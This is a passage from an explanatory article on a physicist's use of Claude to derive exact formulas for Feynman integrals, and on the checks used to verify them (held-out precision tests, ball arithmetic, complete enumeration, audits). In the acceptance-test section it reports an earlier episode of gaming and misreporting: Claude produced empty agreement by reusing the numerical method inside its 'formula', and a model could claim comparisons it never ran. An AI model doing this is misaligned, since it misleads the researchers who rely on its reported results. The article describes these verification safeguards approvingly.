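The choice suited Schwartz as well as Claude, because the method draws on two papers he had co-written. *Applications of the Landau bootstrap* (2024) deals with an integral's singularities, the places where it stops varying smoothly. In 2025 Barrera, Dersy and colleagues showed in *Analytic Regression of Feynman Integrals from High-Precision Numerical Sampling* that a program can find an integral's exact formula if the data are precise enough and one knows roughly which functions to expect. Ordinary formula-fitting programs return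 only approximations. The thirty integrals tested Claude on a method its supervisor had helped to invent, which is an easier test than a problem from a field he didn't know.

### Finding a formula without integrating

In the 1950s and 60s, some physicists tried to work out scattering amplitudes from general principles alone, an approach Geoffrey Chew named the bootstrap. DeepTech describes the version developed over the past twenty years. Physicists add conditions that the answer must satisfy until only one candidate is left, instead of calculating the integral directly. This has worked very well in the most symmetric theories, but more realistic theories often supply too few conditions. Physicists then evaluate the integral at a few points, sometimes to more than a thousand digits, and use those values to choose among the remaining candidates.

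A toy example shows the idea. Take the area under the curve 1/(x + s) between x = 0 and x = 1, for a positive number s, and suppose that nobody knows how to integrate it. The curve blows up at x = −s. The area can only become singular when that point reaches one end of the range, which happens at s = 0 and s = −1. Functions that are singular in just those places include ln s and ln(1 + s), so a reasonable guess is

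A ln s + B ln(1 + s) + C

with three unknown numbers. For very large s, the curve is almost flat at zero, so the area must shrink to nothing. That forces B = −A and C = 0. One unknown is left, and one numerical value is enough to fix it. At s = 1 a computer gives the area as 0.693147..., which is ln 2, so A = −1 and the formula is ln(1 + s) − ln s.

The guess could still be wrong, so it needs a test at a value of s that wasn't used to find it. At s = 2, the formula gives 0.405465..., and measuring the area directly gives the same digits.

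### The five stages

A real Feynman integral needs more complicated functions and many more unknowns, but the work follows a similar order. Schwartz divides the work into five stages.

Programs first use the diagram alone to find every place where the integral could be singular. One such place is the energy at which the particles in the loops could become real. In the "sunrise" diagram, where three lines join the same two points, that happens when the energy equals the sum of the three masses. The singular places determine the alphabet of the answer, a finite list of expressions called letters. The toy integral has two letters, s and 1 + s, and the central-mass double box has seven. Public programs could already find the singularities, but Schwartz found none that turned them into an alphabet and a list of unknown coefficients. Claude therefore wrote two programs for this step.

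The second stage is to work out which kind of function the letters go into. The programs impose the condition that every internal particle has exactly its proper mass, and look at what remains of the integral. This often contains the square root of a polynomial. If the polynomial has degree one or two, a change of variable removes the root. In the simplest cases the answer then consists of polylogarithms, which generalise the logarithm:

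Liₙ(x) = x + x²/2ⁿ + x³/3ⁿ + ...

For n = 1 this is −ln(1 − x). The number n is the function's weight, a measure of its complexity.

If the polynomial has degree three or four, generally no substitution removes the root. The polynomial then defines an elliptic curve, which over the complex numbers is shaped like the surface of a doughnut, and the answer contains elliptic functions. Harder integrals involve higher-dimensional shapes known as K3 surfaces and Calabi–Yau varieties. Physicists have much more practice with polylogarithms than with any of these. The physics blog post *Cabinet of Curiosities* (4gravitons, 2022) explains that physicists know how to break polylogarithms into simpler parts and can sometimes guess the answer well enough to skip the integral.

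The alphabet and the type of function together determine the most general formula allowed, which contains every permitted function of the right weight, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. A polylogarithm of weight four comes from four nested integrations, each using one letter, so an alphabet of seven letters allows 7⁴ = 2,401 four-letter strings before any conditions apply.

Exact conditions then cut this list down. The formula can be singular only at the places already found. Only some letters can come first in a string, because the integral's first singularities must occur at energies where real particles can appear. Differentiating the formula with respect to two variables must give the same result in either order, which rules out many combinations of strings. If swapping two equal masses leaves the diagram unchanged, it must also leave the formula unchanged. After this third stage,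 many polylogarithmic integrals have no unknown coefficients left, while others have between a hundred and a thousand.

In the fourth stage, programs evaluate the integral to high precision and use the values to constrain the surviving coefficients. They don't have to evaluate every integral separately, since integrals with the same lines but different powers of the factors are related. The area under xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ shows how. If I(a, b) stands for that area, then

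I(a + 1, b) = (a + 1)/(a + b + 2) × I(a, b)

and a similar rule lowers b. By repeating these steps, anyone can reduce all the areas to I(0, 0), which is 1. Feynman integrals reduce in the same way to a small set called master integrals, although "small" is relative: one two-loop diagram on Schwartz's list has 98 of them.

To evaluate the master integrals, the programs mostly use auxiliary-mass flow, which adds an artificial mass to the lines of the diagram. The integral is simple when this mass is very large, and a differential equation then gives the integral's value as the mass falls to zero. According to DeepTech, Yan-Qing Ma's group at Peking University developed the method, its original program, and one of the two main programs for the reduction. Beyond polylogarithms, BootLoops can also carry known values from one point to another with a proven bound on the error.

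In the fifth stage, another program looks for the exact constants behind the long decimals.

Some integrals need a different route. If a physicist knows the differential equation for an integral and its exact value at one point, solving the equation gives the answer. For the toy integral the equation is

dI/ds = 1/(1 + s) − 1/s

and the starting value is zero at infinite s. BootLoops decides between the two routes before it spends time on sampling. An elliptic curve has two independent periods, which are the integrals around the two kinds of loop on the doughnut. The second stage supplies only one of them. When an integral mixes both, Schwartz notes, no set of constant coefficients can match it everywhere, so he sends it to the differential-equation route.

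Physicists can also compute many polylogarithmic integrals directly, without guessing. Giroux, Mizera and Salvatori (2026) released a package that integrates them symbolically, provided the variables can be integrated out one at a time in a suitable order. The bootstrap is more useful where this method fails, as it does for most of Schwartz's thirty integrals.

### Recognising 7ζ(3)

The fifth stage relies on integer-relation search. One of the constants that came out of Schwartz's calculations is 7ζ(3), where

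ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + ... = 1.2020569...

A constant fixes the starting value for the three-loop "banana", a diagram in which four lines of equal mass join the same two points. Suppose a program has calculated this constant as 8.41439832211716, but nobody knows its exact form. Someone who suspects it is a multiple of ζ(3) can divide by ζ(3) and get 7.00000000000000, which suggests that the constant is 7ζ(3).

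Usually there are several suspects. Other constants of weight three include π² ln 2 and ln³ 2, so the program has to look for whole numbers a, b and c such that

a ζ(3) + b π² ln 2 + c ln³ 2 = 8.41439832211716

to the last digit. The answer is a = 7, b = 0, c = 0. But with a shorter decimal, plenty of other combinations would fit.

To estimate the number of accidental matches, let the integers a, b and c range from −25 to 25. There are 51 × 51 = 2,601 ways to choose a and c. For each choice, changing b moves the total in steps of π² ln 2, or about 6.84, so the chance that some total falls inside a narrow interval of width w is about w/6.84. The expected number is therefore 2,601w/6.84, or about 380w.

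If the program had calculated only 8.41, w would be 0.01 and we would expect about four accidental matches. One of them is −3ζ(3) + 2π² ln 2 − 5 ln³ 2, which is 8.4109. With 8.414, the expected number falls to 0.4, but −17ζ(3) + 3π² ln 2 + 25 ln³ 2 still matches, at 8.4139. With all fourteen decimals, the expected number is about four in a trillion, so the match with 7ζ(3) is almost certainly not an accident.

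This advantage shrinks quickly with more candidates. Each extra constant multiplies the number of combinations by 51. With ten constants of similar size instead of three, even fourteen decimals would leave about three accidental matches, and the program could not identify the right one. Determining a hundred such coefficients from a single value would take about 170 digits. Using values at several points reduces the number of digits needed from each, because the same coefficients have to work at all of them, but each value still needs many digits.

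No program could try 51¹⁰⁰ combinations one by one. The standard algorithms, PSLQ and LLL, avoid this. LLL starts with a row of numbers for each constant. The row has a 1 in that constant's own column, and its last column holds the constant multiplied by a huge power of ten and rounded. Adding and subtracting whole multiples of the rows produces new rows. If all the entries in a new row are small, the multiples are small and the constants nearly cancel, which is what an integer relation looks like. LLL finds such rows efficiently.

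Schwartz accepts a relation only if its coefficients are far smaller than the largest that the available digits could determine. The same relation must also appear at two different working precisions, and the program must recover a known relation planted as a control. When a search finds nothing, PSLQ can establish that no relation exists with coefficients below a stated size. The constant then stays in the formula as its defining integral. For some elliptic curves, mathematicians don't expect a classical name to exist.

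### The acceptance test

After the five stages there is a candidate formula F(s), where s stands for the masses and energies. Schwartz compares it with I(s), a numerical value of the same integral that the programs obtain separately, and accepts the formula if

|F(sₖ) − I(sₖ)| / |I(sₖ)| < 10⁻³⁰ for every held-out point sₖ

A held-out point is a set of masses and energies not used at any stage of the derivation. The formula has to pass at two working precisions (the number of digits carried through the calculation), because a match that depends on rounding would probably disappear at the higher precision.

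The test would be weak without held-out points, because twenty whole-number coefficients between −25 and 25 can take about 10³⁴ combinations of values, enough to match almost any single number to thirty digits. A formula fitted this way would fail at the next point, just as (ln 2)/s matches the toy integral at s = 1 but gives 0.347 instead of 0.405 at s = 2.

Schwartz also requires an explicit formula made of named functions and constants, or constants defined by written-out integrals, and a separate program that evaluates the formula at any point and to any precision. DeepTech describes the program as a Python script that runs on an ordinary laptop. The script may not call auxiliary-mass flow, because the "formula" would then be just another run of the numerical method. Claude had produced empty agreement of that kind in December. According to the BootLoops website, the standard exists to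 stop AI from cheating, because a model can't fake thirty correct digits.

It can still claim to have run a comparison that it never ran. The script lets someone else run the comparison.

### What thirty matching digits leave open

Schwartz puts the probability that two independently computed numbers agree to thirty digits by coincidence at about 10⁻³⁰, which is a fair estimate if the numbers are unrelated. Even if Claude tried a billion unrelated formulas against the same value, the chance of an accidental match would be only about 10⁻²¹. But a formula that matches can still be wrong for reasons other than coincidence.

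Auxiliary-mass flow often supplies both the values used to fit the formula and the values used to test it. The reduction to master integrals is separate, but a fault in the flow program could shift both sets of values by the same amount, and the comparison would not reveal it. BootLoops includes two older numerical programs, pySecDec and FIESTA, because they share no code with the rest. They use a different integration method and reach far fewer digits, but a few digits would be enough to expose a missing factor of two.

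The formula and the numerical value may also both describe the wrong integral. If Claude puts a mass on the wrong line of a diagram and uses that description for both, they will agree to any number of digits. One BootLoops program compares the set-up with the diagram before the calculation starts, which should catch this kind of mistake, but it can't check whether a physicist needed that diagram. The wrong factorization formula in December was an error of this kind, and computing more digits would not have revealed it.

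A formula can also be right at the tested points and wrong elsewhere. For positive s, ln(s²) and 2 ln s are equal, but at s = −1 the first is 0 and the second, with the usual definition of the logarithm, is 2πi. Feynman integrals change their behaviour in a similar way when the energy becomes high enough to create new particles, so a formula needs held-out test points on both sides of each such threshold within the range where it will be used.

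Numerical agreement is not a proof, as Schwartz himself says. In one famous near miss, the number e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth. The relative difference is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, so as a "formula" for the whole number it would fail his test by a factor of only three. The theory of modular functions explains why the two numbers are so close, and that theory is close to the mathematics that supplies many of the functions for elliptic integrals. In a case like this, 10⁻³⁰ is not even roughly the probability of a false match. A couple of extra digits would reveal the difference, though, and Schwartz treats thirty digits as a minimum and tests many of his results to sixty or a hundred. A formula that depends on s must also match at every held-out point, which makes this kind of near miss much less likely.

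A symbolic proof would show that the formula and the integral obey the same differential equation and have exactly the same value at one starting point. For the toy integral, this takes one line: the derivative of ln(1 + s) − ln s is 1/(1 + s) − 1/s, and both the formula and the area vanish at infinite s. For a four-loop integral, it can be a research project. Physicists have long accepted numerical identifications instead, and Schwartz cites Stefano Laporta's high-precision work on the electron's magnetism as an example.

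When a formula can't pass the test, Schwartz reports a weaker or different result, such as a numerical value with a proven error bound, a formula in which some constants remain as integrals, or a proof that no function of the proposed kind equals the integral.

### The thirty integrals

According to DeepTech, the thirty integrals took a few weeks. Claude kept returning to the logarithmic functions, and Schwartz pushed it towards elliptic ones. Claude extended its existing tools and wrote much of the extra software itself, sometimes borrowing from pure mathematics.

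The integrals have between one and four loops. Twenty-four came from the bootstrap and six from solving differential equations. The table groups them by the geometry found in the second stage. Its last column gives the range of digits to which Schwartz checked each group against separately computed values.

| Geometry | Integrals | Examples | Matching digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sphere (polylogarithms) | 8 | Central-mass double box, three-loop ladder | 66 to 112 |
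| Elliptic curve | 17 | Sunrises, kites, part of the production of a Higgs boson from two gluons | 37 to 308 |
| K3 surface | 2 | Three-loop bananas | 47 to at least 110 |
| Calabi–Yau threefold | 2 | Four-loop bananas | 45 to 116 |
| Listed separately | 1 | A three-loop diagram for light scattering off light | 33 to 72 |

All thirty clear the minimum, some narrowly. Schwartz's own list has a higher figure, at least 461 digits for the three-loop ladder, but that measures agreement with a formula already in the literature. The separate numerical check reached 72 digits. Schwartz also lists the two bananas with specially chosen masses at 195 and 197 digits, but that is the precision to which he verified that he had identified their closed forms correctly. The independent checks reached 47 and 45 digits.

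Other researchers had already computed fifteen of the thirty integrals. Schwartz says that he used their published formulas only for a final comparison, and all fifteen agree. These cases are the best evidence against a mistake shared by both sides of the acceptance test, because other people derived the formulas using different methods and programs. They are weaker evidence that Claude could have done the calculations without the literature, since some of the formulas may well have been in its training data. Schwartz records separately what each calculation took from earlier work, if anything.

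Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the remaining fifteen, so the numerical test is the only check on them. They include a diagram for the production of two W bosons with the exact mass of the top quark, and most of the diagrams for light scattering off light. Some of the results are also narrower than "closed form" may suggest. The formula for the W bosons holds only along one line through the space of possible energies and angles, and several of the sunrise diagrams have fixed mass ratios, such as squared masses of 1, 2 and 3.

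DeepTech reports that, as far as Schwartz knew, nobody had obtained an elliptic Feynman integral purely by bootstrap. This is true only if the result must be the complete function, which is Schwartz's standard. In *Bootstrapping elliptic Feynman integrals using Schubert analysis* (2022), Morales, Spiering and colleagues had already bootstrapped the "symbol" of an elliptic two-loop double box with twelve external particles. A symbol records which strings of letters occur in the answer but leaves out constants of integration, so one can't compute the integral from the symbol alone. Schwartz's elliptic results therefore go further, though the idea of bootstrapping such integrals goes back at least to 2022.

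The thirty results are not thirty independent successes, because a program that handles one sunrise diagram gives Claude a big head start on the next. Half of the entries are variants of four kinds of diagram: five sunrises, four bananas, three kites and three "ice-cream cones". The sunrise is also the two-loop member of the banana family. Schwartz counts a diagram again when he changes its masses or calculates the next term in its expansion. These can still be substantial calculations, since a change of mass can replace one elliptic curve with another that is harder to work with.

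The list doesn't give a success rate either. Its numbering runs from 1 to 35, with 3, 22, 25, 26 and 30 missing, and the BootLoops paper doesn't explain the gaps. The missing entries may be failures, duplicates or unfinished calculations. If all five were failures and every attempt received a number, Claude succeeded in 30 of 35 cases, or 86%. If Schwartz numbered only the integrals that already looked promising, the true rate could be much lower.

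## Building checks for other kinds of calculation

The acceptance test works for Feynman integrals because a physicist can compute the same number in two unrelated ways. Other calculations often have no second method, and sometimes the answer is a complete list or a claim that no formula exists, rather than a number. For these cases, Schwartz uses arithmetic with a proven error bound, searches with a proof that they missed nothing, and proofs that rule out a whole class of formulas.

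### Ball arithmetic

A ball, written m ± r, stands for all the numbers from m − r to m + r. Ball arithmetic follows one rule: if the true inputs lie in their balls, the true result must lie in the ball that comes out. For multiplication, this gives

(m₁ ± r₁)(m₂ ± r₂) = m₁m₂ ± (|m₁|r₂ + |m₂|r₁ + r₁r₂)

so 2 ± 0.01 times 3 ± 0.02 is 6 ± 0.0702. The program also makes the radius slightly larger at each step to cover its own rounding. The number of guaranteed digits is about log₁₀(|m|/r), which here is just under two. The extra cost is modest. As FLINT's *Feature overview* explains, only the midpoint needs full precision, so balls are cheaper than storing both ends of the range. FLINT is a mathematical software library that now includes Arb, the code on which Schwartz built his own program, Baller.

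Schwartz demonstrates the method on Muller's recurrence, a standard example in numerical analysis. Each term depends on the two before it:

xₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/xₙ + 3000/(xₙxₙ₋₁), with x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −4

The next terms are 18.5, 9.378 and 7.801, and the sequence keeps falling towards 6. The true value of x₁₀₀ is about 6.0000000161, but a program using ordinary sixteen-digit arithmetic prints 100.

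The reason is that the sequences obeying this rule have the form

xₙ = (A·100ⁿ⁺¹ + B·6ⁿ⁺¹ + C·5ⁿ⁺¹) / (A·100ⁿ + B·6ⁿ + C·5ⁿ)

The starting values correspond to A = 0, B = 3 and C = −4, so the powers of 6 dominate and the ratio tends to 6. But a rounding error effectively makes A very slightly different from zero, and the A term then grows about seventeen-fold per step relative to the others. An error in the sixteenth digit dominates after roughly 13 steps, and an error in the fiftieth digit after about 41. The sequence then approaches 100.

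People who distrust a result like this usually rerun the program with more digits to see whether the answer changes. Here, sixteen digits and fifty digits both give 100, so rerunning it would seem to confirm the wrong answer. Ordinary arithmetic gives an answer near 6 only with more than roughly 120 digits, and even then the output doesn't show how many digits are correct.

The ball version computes the same midpoints, but the radius grows along with the error. At sixteen or fifty digits of working precision, the program eventually divides by a ball that contains zero. The result could then be anything, so the radius becomes infinite and the program reports x₁₀₀ as 100 ± ∞. The user can see that this answer, though true, is useless. When asked for sixteen digits of x₁₀₀, Baller raises its working precision from 30 to 240 digits and returns 6.0000000160995649. If it can't guarantee the requested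 digits, it returns no number and names the test that failed.

The guarantee covers only the calculation as entered. If Claude had written 300 instead of 3000 in the recurrence, Baller would certify sixteen digits of the wrong sequence.

Balls also can't prove that two numbers are equal. If two balls don't overlap, the numbers differ, but if they do, the numbers may be equal or only very close. Schwartz therefore gets his equalities from exact fractions, or from an integer-relation search followed by a proof or the thirty-digit test.

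They can, however, prove that an equation has a solution. For example, they can show that x² = 2 has exactly one solution between 1.4 and 1.5. At the midpoint, 1.45, x² − 2 is 0.1025. Its slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 throughout the range, so any solution in the range must lie between 1.45 − 0.1025/2.8 and 1.45 − 0.1025/3.0, or roughly between 1.4133 and 1.4159. This smaller range lies inside the original one, which proves that there is exactly one solution. Schwartz applies the Krawczyk test, a version for several equations at once, to a model of how oxygen built up in the Earth's atmosphere. If the test fails, there may or may not be a solution.

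### Bounds that are too wide

Ball arithmetic allows for the largest possible error at every step, so its bounds can be far wider than the actual error. With fifty digits of working precision, Schwartz's ball for x₃₀ in Muller's recurrence is 6.0056486887714211 ± 0.000003. The midpoint is correct to fourteen decimal places, but the radius guarantees only about six digits.

The problem is much worse when one uncertain quantity appears many times. If x is 1 ± 0.1, ball arithmetic gives x − x as 0 ± 0.2, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. Schwartz had this problem with a likelihood for linguistic data, a product of hundreds of factors that all depended on one parameter. The likelihood's true sensitivity to that parameter was a few hundred, but the enclosure had a width of 10²².

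For example, suppose a coin gave 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, and its probability of heads, x, is 0.8 ± 0.01. The likelihood of the sequence is x⁸⁰⁰(1 − x)²⁰⁰. Raising x from 0.8 to 0.81 increases x⁸⁰⁰ and decreases (1 − x)²⁰⁰. These changes nearly cancel, so the likelihood falls by only about 27%. Ball arithmetic gets its upper bound by multiplying the largest x⁸⁰⁰ by the largest (1 − x)²⁰⁰, although no single x gives both. That bound is more than 350 million times the likelihood at x = 0.8.

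An old remedy is the centred Taylor form. The program writes x as 0.8 + t and keeps t as a symbol for as long as possible. The logarithm of the heads factor changes by 1000t − 625t² plus smaller terms, and that of the tails factor by −1000t − 2500t² plus smaller terms. When these are added, the 1000t terms cancel, leaving −3125t² plus smaller terms. The program then puts in the range of t and a proven bound on the smaller terms, which is about 0.01 here. The likelihood therefore varies by a factor of at most about 1.4.

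BootLoops has a routine for this called ERAS, which Schwartz has since reused in population genetics and other statistical work. It comes with test problems whose answers are known, and any adapted version must reproduce those answers. The method works less well when the range of t is large, because the bound on the leftover terms grows. The user then has to keep more terms or split the range into pieces.

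### Searches that must miss nothing

Some questions require a complete list, and a list with one item missing looks just like a complete one. For certain lists, mathematicians know in advance what the items must add up to. Siegel's mass formula gives this total for lattices, which are regular grids of points.

Take the grids in sixteen-dimensional space that have one point per unit of volume and in which the squared distance between any two points is an even whole number. Give each grid a weight of one divided by the number of its symmetries, and count two grids as the same if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. According to the formula, the weights must add up to

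691 / 277,667,181,515,243,520,000

This doesn't reveal how many grids there are or what they look like. One of them, made from two copies of an eight-dimensional grid called E₈, accounts for 286 of the 691 parts. Someone who stopped there would know the list was incomplete. A second grid accounts for the other 405. Together they make up the total, and every grid has a positive weight, so there can't be a third.

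Schwartz applies the formula to string theory, where physicists usually explore candidate universes one at a time. The candidates are the points of lattices. To learn whether any candidate has a certain property, such as holding the shape of the extra dimensions fixed, a physicist needs the full list. A BootLoops program called Terrier enumerates the candidates in exact arithmetic, and the list is complete only if the weights add up to the total from the formula. If a second enumeration method exists, its list must also match.

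A bug that skipped a grid would leave the total short. Most searches have no such total, so when one finds nothing, there is no shortfall to reveal a bug. As a precaution, Schwartz uses a planted control. He hides a target of the right kind and size in the search space and checks that the program finds it. He proposes the same rule for the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script. Failure on pages withheld from the fitting would rule out a proposed reading only if the same test can detect real text that has been disguised.

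One planted control is weak evidence. If a bug makes a program skip 5% of the search space, a target planted at random has a 95% chance of landing in the part the program still searches. It takes about sixty such targets to have a 95% chance of exposing the bug. A few controls placed where a bug is likely, such as at the edges of the space, may be more useful than many random ones. No planted control tests whether the mathematical argument for completeness is right.

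Enumeration can also replace simulation. Suppose a drug counts as promising if at least eight of the 20 patients in a trial respond. If the true response rate is only 20%, the chance of a false alarm is about 3.2%, which can be calculated to any precision by adding up the probabilities of the qualifying outcomes. Trial designers usually simulate a few thousand trials instead. With 5,000 simulations, the estimate would have a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point.

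### Auditing star ratings and ozone readings

Medicare's star ratings raise the same issue of completeness. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, uses cut points to convert quality scores into ratings of one to five stars, and higher ratings bring insurers bonuses. About half of the draft cut points for 2027 became harder to reach, a third stayed the same and the rest became easier, according to a consultancy quoted by Parduhn (2026) in *Half of Medicare Advantage stars thresholds harder to reach in 2027*.

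The usual programs can get stuck on a poor grouping. A common shortcut is to move each score to the group with the nearest average, recalculate the averages and repeat. Suppose the scores 60, 61, 80 and 90 must be split into three groups. If the shortcut starts with 60 alone, 61 alone, and 80 with 90, the averages are 60, 61 and 85. Every score is already nearest to its own group's average, so the shortcut stops, with a total squared distance of 50. The best grouping puts 60 with 61 and leaves 80 and 90 separate, for a total of 0.5. The worse grouping gives the plans that scored 80 and 90 the same rating.

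The method from 1958 can't get stuck in this way. The best groups are always unbroken stretches of the sorted list. Let D(j, k) be the smallest possible total for the first j scores in k groups. Wherever the last group begins, the scores before it must themselves be grouped in the best way, or else someone could improve the whole. So

D(j, k) = the smallest value, over all i, of D(i, k − 1) + S(i + 1, j)

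where S(i + 1, j) is the total for scores i + 1 to j as a single group. The program tries every i, so the final value is the true minimum.

An undated, anonymous web page, *cms star ratings*, says that a CMS rating program stopped its clustering after one round, so the ratings depended on how the data was sorted. The page is weak evidence, but anyone with the program could test the claim by sorting the data differently and running it again. The BootLoops paper doesn't report what Schwartz's audit found, although he titled his companion paper on it *Stars misaligned*. A mismatch with the best grouping would not necessarily mean that CMS had broken its rules, because if the rules prescribe a particular procedure, its result is the official answer.

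The ozone audit instead depends on when regulators drop digits. They drop the decimals from a site's three-year figure, but they have already dropped digits at earlier steps. In a simplified example, a site's annual figures are 70.9, 71.9 and 71.9 parts per billion. Their average is 71.6, which truncates to 71 and exceeds the limit of 70. If regulators truncate the annual figures first, to 70, 71 and 71, the average is 70.7, which truncates to 70, and the site passes.

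Truncating by computer can also introduce errors. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.29 × 100 comes out as 28.999999999999996, which truncates to 28. Ball arithmetic doesn't solve this, because 71 ± 10⁻²⁰ contains some numbers that truncate to 70 and others that truncate to 71. Schwartz therefore recomputes the whole chain in exact arithmetic from the public readings.

His audits can have four outcomes: the published number follows from the published inputs, it follows only under unstated conventions, the published information doesn't determine it, or nobody can examine it. If his figure differs, he reports the size of the difference and the step where it arises, so that the agency can check his claim.

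### Proving that no formula exists

The search for a formula can also end in a proof that there is none of the expected kind, as it did for the anisotropic Watson integral:

W(a, b, c; w) = (1/π³) ∫∫∫ dθ₁ dθ₂ dθ₃ / (w − a cos θ₁ − b cos θ₂ − c cos θ₃)

Each angle runs from 0 to π, and a, b and c are the rates at which a random walker hops along the three axes of a cubic grid. When w = a + b + c, wW is the average number of times the walker visits its starting point, counting the start. If the rates are equal, this average is about 1.516, so the walker has a 34% chance of ever returning.

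Watson found a formula for equal rates in 1939, and Glasser and Zucker simplified it some forty years later. *Lattice Green functions in all dimensions* (2010) calls the history of this result "a saga in itself". Watson's formula contains the square of a complete elliptic integral, a function that also gives the period of a pendulum. When two of the three rates are equal, the answer is a product of two complete elliptic integrals, so it was natural to look for a similar product when all three rates differ.

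The proof compares differential equations. The order of such an equation is the order of its highest derivative. Two complete elliptic integrals, u and v, each satisfy an equation of order two, so u″ is a combination of u and u′, and v″ is a combination of v and v′. Every derivative of the product uv is therefore a combination of four functions: uv, u′v, uv′ and u′v′. The product and its first four derivatives are five functions built from those four, so they must satisfy a linear relation. That relation is a differential equation for uv of order at most four.

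For W, Schwartz and his co-authors started from a series,

W = 1/w + (a² + b² + c²)/(2w³) + ...

and used a BootLoops program, Annihilator, to find an equation of order five that fits the coefficients. A fit to finitely many coefficients is not a proof. They therefore used a technique called creative telescoping, which puts the function under the integral sign into the equation and shows that the result is a sum of derivatives with respect to the angles. These integrate to zero, so W satisfies the equation exactly. Anyone can confirm this identity by differentiating both sides, without relying on Claude.

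Annihilator was also used to prove that W satisfies no equation of lower order. W therefore can't be a product of the kind described above, because such a product would satisfy an equation of order four.

This leaves a loophole, because combining the elliptic integrals with roots or other algebraic functions of w can raise the order. Schwartz closes it with the equation's differential Galois group, which describes the symmetries among its solutions. For general rates this group is SO(5), the group of rotations in five dimensions, which can't be built from the groups of second-order equations. This rules out every function built from solutions of second-order equations, as well as the third-order hypergeometric functions called ₃F₂.

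The order fits earlier results for easier cases. *On the diagonals of rational functions* (2025) gives an equation of order three for equal rates. *Differential algebra on lattice Green functions and Calabi-Yau operators (unabridged version)* (2013) describes an order-four equation that Delves and Joyce found for a lattice with one anisotropy parameter. Order five also appears in cosmology, where *Elliptic master integrals and the one-loop cosmological wavefunction* (2026) derives such an equation, whose solutions obey a relation typical of K3 surfaces.

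The theorem does not rule out every formula for W. For general rates, W is a period of a K3 surface, and BootLoops accepts such periods in its closed forms for Feynman integrals. At one specially constructed set of rates, W has a formula in values of the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The argument also treats W as a function of w, so it does not by itself exclude a simpler formula for W at w = a + b + c, the only value needed to calculate the average number of returns.

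The BootLoops paper only outlines the proof. It lists the full version, by Elkies, Grimm and Schwartz, as in preparation, and that version had not appeared by early December 2026. The identity from creative telescoping is easy to check once someone has found it, but the proofs that the order is minimal and that the group is SO(5) need separate checking.

### What each check leaves to judgment

| Check | What it guarantees | How it can fail | What remains a judgment |
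| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance test | The formula matches separate numerical values at the tested points | Both sides share a mistake, or the formula is wrong elsewhere | Whether this was the integral anyone needed |
| Ball arithmetic | The true result of the stated calculation lies inside the ball | The ball is too wide to be useful | Whether the model and the data are right |
| Complete enumeration | The list contains every case in the defined set | A bug skips cases | Whether the set includes the cases that matter |
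| Proof that no formula exists | No formula in the stated class works | The algebra program has a bug | Whether a different kind of formula would do |
| Audit | The published number does or doesn't follow from the published rule and inputs | Inputs or conventions are missing | Whether the rule is a good one |

A calculation can pass its check and still not be worth doing. Many of the connections Claude found between fields were "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first", according to the summary of Schwartz's essay.

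Regulators can be sued over their choice of calculation. After losing a lawsuit to the insurer Clover Health in 2026, CMS recalculated insurers' quality scores. *Elevance sues CMS after Medicare Advantage stars recalculation* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that another insurer, Elevance, then sued, arguing that the agency had used one method for Clover and a different one for everyone else, and that this cost Elevance $115 million. Exact arithmetic could reproduce both calculations, but it could not establish which one CMS should have used.

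## Carrying a method from physics into another field

Schwartz already had the programs when, as Zinner describes, he asked Claude to look beyond physics for problems to apply them to. Claude had to start from a method and look for a question, whereas scientists usually do the reverse. This was possible because, according to the summary of Schwartz's essay, similar calculations "often turn up across very disparate areas of science".

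Claude could recognise such a calculation by its mathematical form. A program that reduces integrals takes in polynomials and exponents, and it works the same way whether the exponents describe the lines of a Feynman diagram or the results of coin tosses, so it will probably run on any equation of the right form. Specialists can easily miss such a match because each field has its own vocabulary. Physicists call one of these exponents a propagator power (a propagator is the factor that an internal line contributes to a Feynman integral), while statisticians call theirs a count. A search for either term is unlikely to find the other field's papers.

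The match with statistics that Claude reported to Schwartz involves what DeepTech calls "evidence integrals". A coin is enough to show it.

### Bayesian evidence

Bayesian evidence is the probability of the data under a hypothesis, averaged over the hypothesis's unknown parameters. The average is weighted by a prior, which states how plausible each parameter value was before anyone saw the data. For a hypothesis M with parameters θ and prior π, the evidence is

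Z = ∫ P(data | θ, M) π(θ | M) dθ

Suppose a coin gives eight heads in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, there is no unknown parameter, and any particular sequence of ten results has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. The rival hypothesis is that heads has an unknown probability x, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible before the tosses. For a given x, a particular sequence with eight heads and two tails has probability x⁸(1 − x)². The average over x is the area under this curve, which is 1/495 by the factorial formula.

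The ratio of the two, called the Bayes factor, is 1024/495, or about 2.1. Someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely before the tosses should now put the probability of a biased coin at about two thirds. This is weak evidence, and Schwartz cites a convention by which a Bayes factor below about three is "not worth more than a bare mention".

The averaging penalises a hypothesis for being flexible. The best single value, x = 0.8, gives the sequence a probability of 0.0067, almost seven times that of the fair coin. But the biased-coin hypothesis also allows values such as x = 0.1, which make eight heads almost impossible and pull the average down.

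### Counts as exponents

The exponents in x⁸(1 − x)² are the data, eight heads and two tails. Other count data lead to an integral of the same kind, as long as the model gives every outcome a probability that is a polynomial in its unknown parameters. If outcome 1 occurs u₁ times, outcome 2 occurs u₂ times and so on, then with a uniform prior

Z = ∫ P₁(x)^u₁ × P₂(x)^u₂ × ... dx

where x now stands for all the parameters, each running from 0 to 1.

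A standard change of variables gives a Feynman integral a similar form. It replaces the loop momenta with one variable for each internal line, and the diagram determines the polynomials. In Schwartz's comparison, the data counts correspond to the propagator powers. In both cases the polynomials stay fixed while these whole numbers change from one integral in the family to the next. The numbers don't appear in exactly the same positions in the two kinds of integral. In the version of the Feynman integral that Schwartz uses, the propagator powers are exponents of the individual variables, and the exponent of the main polynomial depends on the dimension of space-time.

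Integrals that differ only in these whole numbers are related, and physicists find the relations through integration by parts. For the coin, let Z(h, t) be the evidence for h heads and t tails. The function x^(h+1) (1 − x)^(t+1) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its derivative integrates to zero. Written out, this means

(h + 1) Z(h, t + 1) = (t + 1) Z(h + 1, t)

The next toss must be heads or tails, so Z(h, t) is also the sum of Z(h + 1, t) and Z(h, t + 1). Combining the two equations gives

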